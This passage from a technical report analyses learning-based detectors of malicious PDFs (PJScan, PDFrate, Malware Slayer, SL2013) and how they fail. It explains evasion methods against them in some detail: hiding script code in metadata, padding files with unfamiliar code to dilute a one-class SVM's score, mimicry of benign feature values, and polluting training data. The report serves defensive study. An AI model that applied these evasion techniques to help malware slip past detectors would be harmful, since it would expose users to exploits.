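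The extra tokens helped so little for the same reason. Calls to `eval` may well be much more common in malicious scripts than in benign ones, but a learner trained only on malicious files cannot detect that difference. It weights the 4-grams containing `eval` by how often they appear in malware, and `NAME . NAME (` appears more often. Laskov and Šrndić thought that training on both classes might solve this, but they lacked the benign files to try it.

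Many exploits needed a program of some size, for example to fill memory with shellcode, so a few of these patterns were related to the attack. But an exploit needs the program only at run time, so attackers could store the code somewhere PJScan didn't read.

### Eleven scripts that fetched their code from the metadata

PJScan missed 15 of the 52 unknown attacks, and 11 of those files were nearly identical. Each had a single line of visible JavaScript, which passed an entry of the document's metadata dictionary to `setTimeOut`. That entry, which would normally hold something like the author's name, contained the attack code as text. PJScan searches from the Catalog, so it never reached the entry. The entry's name varied between files, but identifier erasure made all 11 lines identical.

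The strongest 4-grams that Šrndić lists for a missed file, such as `( THIS . NAME` and `. NAME . NAME`, fit this line exactly. The file had only about 11 different 4-grams, so its match with the top-ranked `NAME . NAME (` counted for 0.01593, three and a half times as much as in the typical malicious file. But its other matches came from far down the ranking, and there were too few of them to bring the file inside the sphere.

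Without these 11 files, PJScan would have caught 37 of 41 unknown attacks, about 90%, the same level as Wepawet. The researchers had defined an extra token for `setTimeOut`, the function these files used, but it didn't change PJScan's detection rate on unknown attacks.

Šrndić considers this an inherent limit of static detection. A programmer can extend the extractor to search the metadata and any other hiding place that becomes known, but no static method can follow every way a script might assemble its code. In this report's terms, the line that starts the attack is conserved, because the attack cannot run without one, but the 4-grams that PJScan learned to recognise are not conserved.

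### How unfamiliar code changes the score

An attacker can change a program's vector without hiding any of its code, by adding code that does nothing. The effect is easy to calculate for a linear kernel, which is consistent with Šrndić's description of the score as a weighted overlap with the centre.

Let c be the centre of the sphere and x the vector of a file. Since x has length 1, its squared distance from the centre is

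‖x − c‖² = 1 + ‖c‖² − 2(c·x).

Only the last term differs between files, so the verdict depends on the similarity s = c·x alone. With m different 4-grams, each with the value 1/√m, the similarity is

s = (1/√m) · (sum of the centre's weights for the file's 4-grams).

Now suppose that the added code contributes k different 4-grams that are absent from the model. Their weights in the centre are zero, so the sum stays the same, while the number under the square root grows from m to m + k. The new similarity is

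s′ = s · √(m / (m + k)).

For the typical malicious file with 134 different 4-grams, adding 134 unfamiliar ones would reduce the similarity s to 71% of its original value, and adding 402 would halve it. Adding the same 4-grams again has no effect because PJScan ignores counts. PJScan classifies a file as benign once s falls below a threshold that depends on the radius R, so the number of additions needed depends on how far inside the sphere the file started.

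Adding a 4-gram that is in the model also lowers the similarity if its weight is less than about half the average weight of the 4-grams already in the file. Adding a very common one, such as `NAME . NAME (`, to a file that lacks it raises the similarity.

An RBF kernel would not help. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2(x·z), so the kernel's value depends only on the dot product x·z, and unfamiliar 4-grams reduce a file's dot product with every training file by the same factor.

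Laskov and Šrndić described this possibility in 2011. They wrote that adding useless code could make a script look anomalous, and that the attack might be powerful if the attacker knew the profile of the malicious training data. They believed that in practice an attacker without access to that data would struggle to guess what to add.

The first half of their assessment is right, but the second seems too optimistic. An attacker only needs to add 4-grams that malware rarely contains, without knowing which ones have high weights, and the model covers just 4,055 of 57 million combinations. JavaScript's grammar rules out most of the 57 million, so the attacker has fewer to choose from, but the lowest-ranked 4-grams in the model show that valid code produces rare combinations too. The high-ranked patterns are also easy to guess, since they are the most common constructions in the language.

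Comparable data were also public. Contagio distributed malicious PDFs, and Šrndić's project page for *PJScan* offers the source code and a function that prints a file's strongest features next to those of a trained model. Anyone could train a substitute model and see the effect of a change. Šrndić's later experiments with PDFrate succeeded without access to the learned model, which also counts against the 2011 view.

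PJScan had some protection because an attacker would not know its threshold and so could not be sure how many additions were enough. Laskov and Šrndić did not try the attack on PJScan, and the formula does not give the number of additions that would have been needed against their trained model.

They also trusted the training data, arguing that an attacker could upload files to VirusTotal but could not influence how the scanners labelled them. Cao and Yang later tested the effect of mislabelled training files. By Šrndić's account, PJScan's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 69.3% when 21.8% of its training set was polluted, and to 46.2% at 28.2%. The test used only 65 malicious files, and few attackers could supply a fifth of anyone's training data. Still, Šrndić accepts that every one-class SVM is vulnerable to this kind of pollution. It learns from only one class, so there are no benign examples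 to counteract the effect of mislabelled files on the sphere.

### PJScan in other researchers' tests

Smutz and Stavrou trained PJScan on the 5,000 malicious files they had taken from Contagio, with its default settings, and then ran it on their university capture. It could analyse few of the files:

| Malicious files | PJScan gave a verdict | Wrong among these | Detected overall |
|---|---|---|---|
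| Contagio | 85% | 9% | 78% |
| University network | 17% | 36% | 3% |

The 3% is hard to reconcile with the rest of its row. If PJScan gave a verdict on 17% of the files and was right about 64% of those, it detected about 11% of all the files. Either way, it missed at least about 89% of the attacks.

Smutz and Stavrou examined the files by hand and found that many did contain JavaScript, but inside metadata or in damaged parts of the document that PJScan could not parse. They took this as support for searching the raw bytes instead. The 11 files of 2011 were thus an early example of a problem that became common.

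To keep extraction failures out of their 2013 comparison, Šrndić and Laskov used only files from which PJScan could extract a script, 30,157 malicious and 906 benign. PJScan detected 21,695 of the malicious files, or 71.9%. They attributed the 8,462 misses to intricate obfuscation.

PJScan flagged one of the 906 benign files in this test, or 0.11%, compared with about 148 of 908, or 16%, in 2011. The benign files came from Google searches this time instead of VirusTotal, so they may have contained fewer real programs. The malicious training files were different too, and the sphere may have been smaller, which would also help explain why PJScan caught fewer attacks. The experiment does not separate these explanations, but it does show that the false positive rate depended largely on the documents and the model, so neither 0.11% nor 16% describes the method in general.

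Later researchers found that PJScan's failures came more from its extraction step than from its tokens. Šrndić reports that when Jerome and colleagues ran PJScan on files about two years newer than its training data, it could process only 3.9% of them, though it classified 82.19% of those correctly. Carmony and colleagues then replaced PJScan's extractor with one that closely imitates how Adobe Reader finds scripts. They kept the same tokens, 4-grams and learner, and PJScan's true positive rate rose from 68.34% to over 94%.

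Šrndić gives no false positive rate for the modified version, so part of the gain could have come with an increase in false alarms. Even so, a rise of 26 points from a better parser alone means that many of the missed attacks contained the patterns PJScan was trained to find, in code that the original parser had not extracted.

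## PDFrate and Malware Slayer in 2012: counts, positions and metadata

PDFrate never extracts a script, so it skips the step at which PJScan failed most often. Smutz and Stavrou, at George Mason University, expected malicious documents to resemble each other, and to differ from ordinary ones, in traits that have little to do with the particular exploit. They compared this to spam filtering, where a filter can learn from any property of an email, harmful or not. Their program searches the raw bytes of a file with *regular expressions* (patterns that describe text) and turns the matches into 202 numbers for a random forest.

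Malware Slayer, which a group at the University of Cagliari published in the same year, also searches raw bytes, but it only counts keywords.

### The groups of features

The conference paper on PDFrate explains about ten of the features. A technical report that Smutz and Stavrou wrote on an earlier version defines all 135 features the detector had then, and they fall into these groups:

| Group | Features | Examples |
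|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 2 | Size in bytes, PDF version |
| Marker counts | 23 | How often `obj`, `stream`, `/Font` or `/JS` occurs |
| Text fields | 36 | Number of characters in the title, author or producer |
| Document identifiers | 12 | Number of digits in the first identifier |
| Dates | 10 | Creation time, time zone, gap between creation and last change |
| Mismatches | 12 | How often the file gives differing titles or identifiers |
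| Page boxes | 7 | Number of A4, US letter and legal-size boxes |
| Images | 9 | Total pixels, number of images in each of five size bands |
| Ratios | 3 | Number of pages relative to file size |
| Lengths | 6 | Shortest, longest and average stream |
| Positions | 15 | Where in the file the first and last page markers are |

The text fields, identifiers, dates and mismatches together make 70 features, so more than half of the encoding describes metadata.

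A PDF can have two identifiers in its trailer. Editing software should leave the first unchanged for the life of the document and change the second at every revision. PDFrate's `pdfid0_mismatch` feature covers files in which the first identifier has several values, probably because something other than a conventional editor has written to them. Page boxes are rectangles such as the `/MediaBox` in the greeting file, whose 612 by 792 units make a US letter page. PDF allows software to write any character of a name as a hexadecimal code, and seven of the marker counts cover names disguised this way.

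Smutz and Stavrou found their first features by reading documents of each class. They then looked at the files the classifier got wrong, added features that might have helped, and repeated this until the error rate was very low. For the final version they added 67 more, aiming for as many measurements as possible without considering whether each was useful alone. Choosing features by studying the errors on a collection somewhat inflates later scores on that collection, which is one reason to give PDFrate's test on university traffic more weight than its cross-validation on Contagio.

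### Character counts in place of text

PDFrate might record that a title has seven characters, six of them lower-case, but it discards the title itself. Smutz and Stavrou chose this design because the author's name in a malicious file might identify one group of attackers, and a classifier that learned the name would do very well on that group's old files and badly on everyone else's. For the same reason, they removed features about JBIG2 images, which would have tied the classifier to a single vulnerability from 2009.

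Each text field becomes six numbers: its length and its counts of lower-case letters, upper-case letters, digits, dots and other characters. The greeting file names its producer as `Text editor`, which has 11 characters: 9 lower-case letters, 1 upper-case letter, no digits, no dots and 1 other character (the space). Few other programs' names would give the same six numbers. The counts therefore make it harder to learn an attacker's name, but they still roughly identify the software that wrote the file. If a kit for making malicious PDFs always writes the same producer line, a random forest can learn to recognise the kit.

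### What a byte search miscounts

Smutz and Stavrou wrote their own extraction program because existing tools could not handle malformed files. Their program uses regular expressions, which do not need a valid cross-reference table or an intact trailer. It finds `/Font` wherever those five bytes occur, and it measures a stream's length from the marker `stream` to the next `endstream`, ignoring the length given in the dictionary. The researchers call this "fast and loose" extraction and accept that some values will be wrong, because the same file always produces the same values.

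Some of these errors occur because PDFrate also counts old versions of objects that remain in an edited file. If a file gives two different titles, PDFrate records a mismatch without working out which one is current.

Didier Stevens, a security analyst who writes tools for examining PDF files, notes that a byte search can also report `/JS` in a file with no script, because the three bytes happen to occur inside a binary stream. He recommends checking with a real parser, which can distinguish a dictionary key from a chance match in compressed data. If compressed data behave like random bytes, the sequence `/JS` starts at any given position with probability 1/256³, or one in 16.8 million. A megabyte of such data would contain 0.06 chance matches on average, so about 6% of files with that much compressed data would seem to have a script. By comparison, only 2.4% of the undetected files in PJScan's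 collection really had one. The longer marker `/JavaScript` practically never occurs by accident.

PDFrate's most important gap is that it misses every marker inside a compressed object stream. It does count the object streams themselves, and Stevens (2024), in *PDF Object Streams*, advises analysts to look for them early, but ordinary software writes them too.

PDF encrypts strings and streams individually, and Smutz and Stavrou report that feature extraction works well on encrypted documents because structure and metadata stay legible. This is right for the markers and their positions, but less clear for the text fields, since an encrypted title still has a length but no longer has its original letters.

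PDFrate's byte search took 14 minutes to extract the features of 10,000 documents, or 84 milliseconds each, compared with 31 for PJScan on different hardware. Smutz and Stavrou attributed the slowness to their implementation, which read every file once for each pattern, and expected a version that searched for all patterns at once to be about ten times faster.

### Eight values for the greeting file

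The table lists the eight features that ranked highest in the finished classifier, with values worked out by hand from their published definitions. The last column gives the values after a program moves objects 1, 2, 3 and 5 into a compressed object stream, which leaves the document's appearance and behaviour unchanged.

| Feature | What it measures | Greeting file | With an object stream |
|---|---|---|---|
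| `count_font` | `/Font` markers | 0 | 0 |
| `count_javascript` | `/JavaScript` markers | 1 | 0 |
| `count_js` | `/JS` markers | 1 | 0 |
| `count_stream_diff` | `stream` markers minus `endstream` markers | 0 | 0 |
| `pos_box_max` | Position of the last box marker, as a share of file size | 0.357 | No marker |
| `image_totalpx` | Pixels in all images | 0 | 0 |
| `producer_len` | Characters in the producer field | 11 | 0 |
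| `count_obj` | `obj` markers | 5 | 3 |

`/MediaBox` begins 218 bytes into a 611-byte file, so its position is 218 / 611 = 0.357. The pattern for `count_stream_diff` has to ignore the `stream` inside `endstream`, or every file would seem to have too many streams. In the last column, the three remaining `obj` markers belong to the drawing instructions, the object stream and a compressed cross-reference table.

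Five of the eight values change although the document still shows the same black square and greeting. So the raw-byte encoding measures how a program saved the file as well as what the file contains. A long, benign report full of text can also have a font count of zero if the software that wrote it compressed the font dictionaries.

### A forest of 1,000 trees

Smutz and Stavrou trained a random forest of 1,000 trees. At every branching point, the algorithm draws 43 of the 202 features at random and uses whichever best separates the training files that reach that point. The default number to draw is the square root of the number of features, about 14 here. Smutz and Stavrou tried other settings and found that three times the default worked best.

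The random draw forces the trees to differ. If every tree could choose from all 202 features, most would begin with the same strong one. With 43 candidates, a given feature is available at a given branching point 21% of the time. The chance that none of six particular features is available is

(159/202) · (158/201) · (157/200) · (156/199) · (155/198) · (154/197) ≈ 0.23,

so about 77% of the trees can use at least one of the six strongest features in their first test, and the other 23% have to start with something else.

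Files that the first forest classifies as malicious go to a second forest, which separates targeted attacks from opportunistic ones. Using two forests let the researchers tune each decision separately.

The choice of learner greatly affected the error rate in their comparison. With default settings on the Contagio files, the error rate was 0.19% for the random forest, 17% for a support vector machine, and 27% for naive Bayes, a simple method that treats every feature as independent evidence. The 17% is weak evidence about support vector machines in general, because default settings can suit a particular encoding poorly. Šrndić and Laskov later obtained error rates far below 1% with a support vector machine and a different encoding.

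### Results on Contagio and on the university network

The table shows PDFrate's results at four thresholds, given as the share of trees that had to vote "malicious":

| Votes needed | Contagio: caught of 5,000 | Contagio: false alarms of 5,000 | University: caught of 297 | University: false alarms of 99,703 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | not published | not published | 277 | 21 |
| 70% | 4,971 | 0 | 281 | 57 |
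| 60% | 4,981 | 0 | 283 | 132 |
| 50% | 4,990 | 4 | 297 | 243 |

The Contagio figures come from tenfold cross-validation. For the university files, Smutz and Stavrou trained on Contagio and tested on the captured traffic, which was months newer. At the 50% threshold, the forest caught all 297 malicious files but also raised 243 false alarms, 45% of its warnings. Most of the traffic came from about six days, so an operator would have had around 40 false alarms a day. At 80%, the forest raised 21 false alarms, 7% of its warnings, and missed 20 malicious files.

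The false positive rate at the 50% threshold was 0.08% on Contagio and 0.24% on the university network. The harder, more realistic set of ordinary documents raised the error, but the detector remained usable, as in SL2013's comparison of benign files.

The classifier detected all 297 files, but 14 received only 50% to 60% of the votes, and a slightly higher threshold would have missed them. In the technical report's test on nearly the same traffic, 16 files likewise crossed the threshold together. Files that cross together are probably near-copies of one another, in which case detecting the 14 amounts to one correct decision rather than 14. Even if all 297 files were independent, detecting every one would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1%.

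PDFrate did well on the traffic even though most of the variants in it did not occur in Contagio, its training data. At the 50% threshold, its second forest mislabelled 3 of the 286 opportunistic files and none of the 11 targeted ones, though 11 files are too few for a firm estimate.

### What the six strongest features reflect

To rank the features, Smutz and Stavrou used a measure called *mean decrease in accuracy*. Each tree trains on a random sample that leaves out about a third of the files. The software runs these left-out files through the tree, shuffles the values of one feature among them, runs them again, and records how much worse the tree does. The average over all trees is the feature's importance. Six features stood somewhat apart from the rest:

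| Feature | What it reflects | Whether an exploit needs it |
|---|---|---|
| `count_font` | Whether the document has text to display | No, unless the exploit is in the font itself |
| `count_javascript` and `count_js` | Whether a script is visible in the raw bytes | Most need a script, but not a visible marker |
| `count_stream_diff` | Damaged or careless file construction | Generally no |
| `pos_box_max` | How much of the file comes after the last page description | No |
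| `image_totalpx` | Whether the document has pictures | No particular number of pixels |

The font count ranked first, though it has almost nothing to do with the attack. A page needs a font to show text, and the barest malicious files show no text. An attack through a faulty TrueType font needs only one font, whereas the forest uses the number of fonts.

The script markers are the features most closely tied to the exploit. Smutz and Stavrou note that JavaScript was often not strictly required to trigger a bug but was usually the most practical way to do it, and they thought attackers might find these features hard to change. The script itself is hard to change, but the raw count is easier. It can fall to zero, as the table for the greeting file shows, or rise if an attacker adds harmless scripts.

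A well-formed file has as many `stream` markers as `endstream` markers, and a difference suggests that someone assembled the file by hand or with a crude tool. Reader programs tolerate such mistakes, so attackers had little reason to correct them. The position of the last box marker is probably useful because it comes early in a file that has one page near its beginning and a large block of attack code after it, whereas page descriptions in a long document tend to continue towards the end. Smutz and Stavrou do not explain this feature's ranking, so this is a guess from its definition.

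The 25 strongest features also include the time zones of the creation and last-modified dates. These time zones can only reflect where the attackers' computers were or what their tools wrote by default.

Two malicious files that Smutz and Stavrou dissected show the difference between an exploit and the document around it. Both exploited the same Adobe Reader bug, CVE-2009-4324. One was a 2 kB file from web traffic with hardly any structure beyond what the attack needed. Most of its code was in an object labelled as the `Creator` metadata entry, much like in the 11 files that PJScan had missed. PDFrate's random forest classified the file as malicious with 100% of the votes, without analyzing any of the code.

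The other was a 4 MB email attachment aimed at a particular victim. It contained two font objects and the text of a news story about the US Senate, apparently because the attacker had built it from an existing harmless file. The victim never saw this content because the attack opened a different document as a decoy. The file received 84.4% of the votes, enough for a warning at the usual threshold. Fonts alone were not enough to make a file pass as harmless, and this one still had other giveaways, such as a stream marked as compressed that was not.

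### Mimicry on feature values

In a *mimicry* attack, someone changes a malicious file's features to resemble those of benign files. Smutz and Stavrou simulated one by changing the extracted feature values rather than the files themselves. For each of the six strongest features, they replaced the malicious files' values with random draws from a normal distribution that had the benign files' mean and standard deviation for that feature. They then ran the altered vectors through the forest. In a separate experiment, they trained a new forest without those six features.

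| Features affected (cumulative) | Error after mimicry | Malicious files missed, at most | Error after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14% | 0.3% | 0.14% |
| `count_font` | 12.26% | 24.5% | 0.21% |
| and `count_javascript` | 17.04% | 34.1% | 0.28% |
| and `count_stream_diff` | 20.01% | 40.0% | 0.28% |
| and `count_js` | 20.07% | 40.1% | 0.29% |
| and `pos_box_max` | 22.18% | 44.4% | 0.29% |
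| and `image_totalpx` | 22.30% | 44.6% | 0.29% |

The error rates understate how many attacks got through, because they cover both classes and half the files were benign. An error of 22.30% on 10,000 files is 2,230 mistakes. The simulation changed only malicious files, and the forest made about 14 mistakes in all before it, so at least 2,216 of the 2,230 must be missed attacks. With 5,000 malicious files, the miss rate rose from well under 1% to between 44.3% and 44.6%. Changing the font count alone let about a quarter of the attacks through.

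Adding `count_js` to the list barely changed the result, because a script action in a PDF normally has both `/JavaScript` and `/JS`, and the forest had already lost most of the information in the pair.

Yet deleting all six features only doubled the error, from about 14 mistakes to 29. The importance ranking measures how much a trained forest relies on a feature, which in this case was very different from how much a new forest would need it.

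Suppose, for example, that nearly every malicious file lacks fonts, pictures and a title, while nearly every benign file has all three. Most trees will test the font count first because it separates the files slightly better than the other two features. If an attacker adds fonts to a malicious file, these trees send it down the branch for files with fonts. Nearly all the training files on that branch were benign, so the algorithm did not add a test of the title there, and the trees classify the file as benign although it still has no title. If the researcher had removed the font count before training, the trees would have tested the title or the pictures first and detected the file.

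The 0.29% is reassuring for a defender who knows in advance which features an attacker will change. But the features the classifier relies on after a deletion are no more closely tied to the exploit. The next in the ranking are the length of the producer field, the number of objects, the mismatched identifiers and the position of the end-of-file marker, and an attacker can set all of these too. The result shows that Contagio's malicious files differed from its benign ones in many ways, so the classifier can do without some features, but this redundancy doesn't make any of them hard to fake.

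Smutz and Stavrou concede that the simulated values may be illogical. Counts that are small in most documents and huge in a few often have a standard deviation at least as large as their mean, and a normal distribution with those parameters gives a negative number at least 16% of the time. No real file has a negative count, and a tree would treat one like zero, as typical of malware. A careful attacker would avoid those values and might do more harm than the simulation. But the simulation may also overstate the threat, because it assumed that an attacker could set all six values freely without breaking the exploit or disturbing other features. In a real file, adding pages and images also changes the size, the ratios and the positions.

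### Training on altered files

Deleting features removes information that still helps detect attackers who do not use mimicry. Smutz and Stavrou therefore tried a milder remedy, which they call perturbation. They applied the same random replacement to a fraction of the malicious training files, kept the malicious labels, trained a random forest on the result, and tested it on both ordinary and mimicked data.

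| Malicious training files altered | Error on original data | Error on mimicked data |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.14% | 26.12% |
| 0.05% | 0.14% | 14.11% |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 9.19% |
| 0.5% | 0.15% | 1.80% |
| 1% | 0.16% | 1.13% |
| 5% | 0.21% | 0.69% |
| 10% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| 50% | 0.26% | 0.16% |
| 100% | 2.06% | 0.12% |

The first row should match the last row of the mimicry experiment, but the error was 26.12% in that experiment and is 22.30% here. The technical report attributes small discrepancies between its tables to random values in the classifier and the altered data. A gap of nearly four points seems large for that, since both figures are averages of five runs. The technical report also has a gap in the same direction (25.68% against 23.30%). The two experiments may have differed in some procedural detail. By the same arithmetic as before, an error of 26.12% would mean that more than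 half of the malicious files evaded detection.

Altering just 0.05% of the files, two or three out of 5,000, nearly halved the error on mimicked data. With 1% altered, about 50 files, the error fell to 1.13% with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary data. The example of the fonts and the title suggests why. An altered file goes down the branch for files with fonts but keeps its malicious label, so the algorithm has to add a test there to separate it from the benign files. Even one such file can be enough to add the test to a given tree.

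Altering every malicious file made the forest worse on ordinary data, at 2.06%, since it no longer had any training examples of unaltered malware.

Smutz and Stavrou concluded that the classifier resisted mimicry even when the attacker knew the features, the method and the training data, but their experiment does not support a claim that strong. They trained and tested the forest on the same artificial attack, which drew values for the same six features from the same distribution, so the forest could have relied on quirks of the simulation. For example, unless the researchers removed negative counts, a tree could learn that a file with a negative font count is always malicious, a rule that would be useless against real files. An attacker who knew about the perturbation could also change some of the other 196 features.

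The experiment does show, more narrowly, that training examples can make a forest stop relying on a particular feature by itself. Finding out how far mimicry could go required an attack on real files, which Šrndić and Laskov (2014) carried out against the online version of PDFrate in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*.

### Malware Slayer's keyword counts

*A Pattern Recognition System for Malicious PDF Files Detection* (Maiorca, Giacinto and Corona, 2012) introduced the detector now known as Malware Slayer. Its encoding is simpler than PDFrate's. Each feature is the number of times one keyword, a PDF name such as `/Page` or `/JavaScript`, occurs in the file.

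The researchers took the counts with PDFiD, a small program that Stevens had written for sorting suspicious documents. PDFiD scans a file's raw bytes and counts a fixed list of words, among them `obj`, `stream`, `/Page`, `/Encrypt`, `/ObjStm` and `/JS`, giving both the total and the number in disguised spelling. Stevens kept it simple because a complete PDF parser is so complex that it is bound to contain security bugs, which a malicious document could exploit in the analyst's own tool. Counting bytes instead of parsing them reduces this risk, but PDFiD, like PDFrate, misses names inside object streams.

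PDFiD can also count every name it finds instead of only those on its usual list, and the Cagliari group used their training files to choose which of these keywords to keep. For malicious and benign files separately, they counted how many files contained each keyword and used *k-means clustering* to split the keywords into a frequent group and a rare group. The method starts with two centres, assigns each value to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its values, and repeats until nothing changes. If five keywords occur in 100%, 90%, 80%, 10% and 5% of the files, the centres settle at 90% and 7.5%, and the first three keywords count as frequent. The final list combined the frequent keywords from both classes.

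The greeting file has 23 names in its raw bytes, 20 of them distinct. `/Type` occurs three times, `/Pages` twice, and the other 18 once each. If the selected names were `/Type`, `/Page`, `/Font` and `/JS`, the file's vector would be (3, 1, 0, 1).

This method has a clear advantage over PDFrate's because nobody needs to know in advance which parts of the format attackers use. However, it also makes the choice of features depend more on which files were collected. A keyword gets onto the list because many malicious files contain it, perhaps because one popular tool writes it, and the clustering can't distinguish such a keyword from one that the exploits need. A keyword that only a few attacks depend on ends up in the rare group, and the classifier doesn't use it.

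The vector also doesn't record where a keyword occurs. A `/JS` that runs when the document opens counts the same as one attached to a button on page 40, and a `/Font` that no page uses counts the same as one that displays the text. An attacker can therefore raise a count by adding objects that have no effect on the document. Lowering a count is harder if the keyword is part of the exploit, unless an object stream hides it.

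Malware Slayer, like PDFrate, used a random forest classifier. Maiorca and colleagues reported that it was more effective than the other research tools they compared it with and than most commercial antivirus products, and they suggested running it alone or alongside an installed antivirus. Comparisons with antivirus products favor a detector trained on files from the same collection as the test files, because the products had no such training. Some advantage over signatures would still be unsurprising, because the scanners missed many disguised files in the tests by Tzermias and colleagues.

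Members of the same group later described the limits of this kind of encoding. In *A Structural and Content-based Approach for a Precise and Robust Detection*, Maiorca, Ariu and colleagues (2015) wrote that earlier detectors used either the structure or the content of a PDF file, which made targeted attacks and attacks without JavaScript hard to catch. Their new system combined the two and added a more capable parser. They reported that it was significantly more accurate than other static methods, especially on deliberately manipulated malware.

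## SL2013 and Hidost, 2013 to 2016: paths through the object tree

PDFrate and Malware Slayer count a name such as `/JS` wherever its bytes occur in a file. SL2013, which Šrndić and Laskov published in 2013, instead parses the file, walks the tree of objects from the Catalog, and records the chain of names that leads to each value. It can therefore distinguish a script that runs when the document opens from one attached to a button, but it does not encode the script's text.

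### How SL2013 lists the paths

A *structural path* is the chain of names from the Catalog to a leaf, which is an object without children. Numbers, strings, names, empty arrays and empty dictionaries are all leaves. In the greeting file, the Catalog's `/Pages` entry leads to a dictionary whose `/Count` entry is the number 1, so the path to that number is `/Pages/Count`. Array elements have no names and all share one path. SL2013 counts how often each path occurs, and these counts form the file's *bag-of-paths*.

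A file can contain several routes to the same object, and loops make some routes endless, such as `/Pages/Kids/Parent/Kids/Parent` and so on in the greeting file. SL2013 therefore uses a *breadth-first search*, which visits everything one step from the Catalog, then everything two steps away, and never enters an object twice. Each object keeps only its shortest path. Šrndić and Laskov assumed that the shortest path was also the most meaningful. They had no proof, but in their experience the results made sense.

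In the greeting file, the search starts at the Catalog and finds one leaf, `/Type`, and two dictionaries, under `/OpenAction` and `/Pages`. One step further it finds four more leaves and the array `/Pages/Kids`, which leads to the page. The page's `/Parent` entry refers to an object that the search has already visited, so SL2013 treats the reference as a leaf and goes no further. The finished list has ten paths:

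| Path | What it leads to | Count | Frequency | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/OpenAction/JS` | The text of the script | 1 | 0.077 | 1 |
| `/OpenAction/S` | `/JavaScript` | 1 | 0.077 | 1 |
| `/Pages/Count` | 1 | 1 | 0.077 | 1 |
| `/Pages/Kids/Contents/Length` | 16 | 1 | 0.077 | 1 |
| `/Pages/Kids/MediaBox` | 0, 0, 612 and 792 | 4 | 0.308 | 1 |
| `/Pages/Kids/Parent` | The reference back to object 2 | 1 | 0.077 | 1 |
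| `/Pages/Kids/Resources` | An empty dictionary | 1 | 0.077 | 1 |
| `/Pages/Kids/Type` | `/Page` | 1 | 0.077 | 1 |
| `/Pages/Type` | `/Pages` | 1 | 0.077 | 1 |
| `/Type` | `/Catalog` | 1 | 0.077 | 1 |

The title and producer are missing because SL2013, like PJScan, searches only from the Catalog. It would not find code that an attacker had stored in those fields, but it would still record the path of the action that starts the code.

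The PDF standard does not fix the order of a dictionary's entries, so SL2013 sorts them alphabetically. Without sorting, two files with the same structure could produce different paths whenever two routes to an object were equally short. Such ties occur in ordinary documents, for example when the opening action jumps to a page named under the key `/D`. That page is as close to the Catalog through `/OpenAction/D` as through `/Pages/Kids`. Since O comes before P, SL2013 lists the page's contents under `/OpenAction/D`. If `/OpenAction` names the page directly, that route is shorter, and the page's paths begin with `/OpenAction` alone.

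### Three encodings and 6,087 features

The last three columns of the table show the encodings that Šrndić and Laskov tried. The count encoding is the number of times a path occurs. The frequency encoding divides this by the file's total path count, which is 13 in the example. The binary encoding records only whether the path occurs at all. They chose the binary encoding because it detected malicious files slightly better, but they didn't publish the figures or explain why it did better.

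Document length may be part of the explanation. A 300-page document can have 1,200 numbers under `/Pages/Kids/MediaBox`, and the greeting file has 4. Unless the researcher rescales the counts, this one path puts the two files so far apart that an RBF kernel treats them as having nothing in common. With the binary encoding, the squared distance between two files is the number of paths that one has and the other lacks. Calling this number d, and using the γ of 0.0025 that the researchers chose, the likeness of two files is

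k = exp(−0.0025 · d).

Files that differ in 11 paths have a likeness of 0.97, and files that differ in 277 paths have a likeness of 0.50.

The full collection contained over 9 million different paths, mainly because PDF lets software invent names. One program may call a font `F1` and another `F42`, which gives two paths for the same kind of object. According to Šrndić, two thirds of the paths occurred in only one file. SL2013 kept the 6,087 paths that occurred in at least 1,000 files.

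Šrndić and Laskov deliberately ignored whether those files were malicious or benign. They argued that picking the paths that best separate the classes would tie the detector to one collection and make it easy for an attacker to add features typical of benign files. Under this rule, SL2013 would discard a path that occurred in 900 malicious files and no benign ones, even though such a path would be an excellent clue. Anything in a file outside the 6,087 paths has no effect on the verdict.

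The encoding also omits the script. A file with the same ten paths but an exploit in place of the greeting would have the same vector, so SL2013 would classify both files the same way. The method can only work if malicious and benign files seldom have the same structure.

### The paths typical of each class

To see which paths mattered, the researchers trained a linear SVM and sorted its weights. These are the ten strongest paths they list for each class:

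| Typical of | Paths | What they reflect | Whether an exploit needs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign files | `/Metadata` | A metadata stream attached to the Catalog | No |
| Benign files | `/Type`, `/Pages/Count`, `/Pages/Kids`, `/Pages/Kids/Contents/Length` | A well-formed Catalog and pages with something on them | No |
| Benign files | `/OpenAction/D`, `/OpenAction/Contents`, `/OpenAction/D/Resources/ProcSet` | A document that opens at a chosen page | No |
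| Benign files | `/StructTreeRoot/RoleMap`, `/PageLayout` | Tags for the logical structure, and a preferred page display | No |
| Malicious files | `/OpenAction`, `/OpenAction/JS`, `/OpenAction/S`, `/OpenAction/Type` | An action on opening, often a script | Only as one of several ways to start a script |
| Malicious files | `/Names/JavaScript`, `/Names/JavaScript/Names` | Scripts in the document's name tree | Only as one of several ways to start a script |
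| Malicious files | `/AcroForm/XFA` | A form in Adobe's XML Forms Architecture, which can hold a script | Only if the attack uses such a form |
| Malicious files | `/Names/EmbeddedFiles` | An attached file | Only if the attack carries one |
| Malicious files | `/Pages/Kids/Type`, `/StructTreeRoot` | Ordinary pages and document structure | No |

Some of these paths, such as `/OpenAction` and `/Names/JavaScript`, normally lead to a dictionary and not to a leaf. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) describes the extraction as recording a path to every object, inner ones included, which would explain their presence. (That paper calls the detector Hidost, as many later ones do, but the 6,087 features it describes are those of SL2013.)

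The benign paths describe things that malware authors left out. Šrndić and Laskov explain that malicious files rarely jump to a page when they open and are often not well formed. An exploit works with or without these paths, so they are incidental features that an attacker can add.

The paths typical of malicious files are more closely tied to the attack, but the attack does not depend on any particular one of them. An exploit that uses a script needs some path containing `/JS`, but the names before `/JS` can vary, and the 6,087 features encode each location as unrelated to the others.

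`/StructTreeRoot` counts towards malicious and `/StructTreeRoot/RoleMap` towards benign, so the two weights partly cancel in a tagged document. A high weight does not prove that a path is suspicious by itself, because the weights of a linear SVM describe how the features work together.

### Results in the laboratory and over ten weeks

| Test | Malicious files caught, decision tree | Malicious files caught, RBF SVM | False positive rate, decision tree | False positive rate, RBF SVM |
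|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign files from Google | 99.725% | 99.885% | 0.056% | 0.011% |
| Benign files from VirusTotal | 99.767% | 99.885% | 0.086% | 0.034% |
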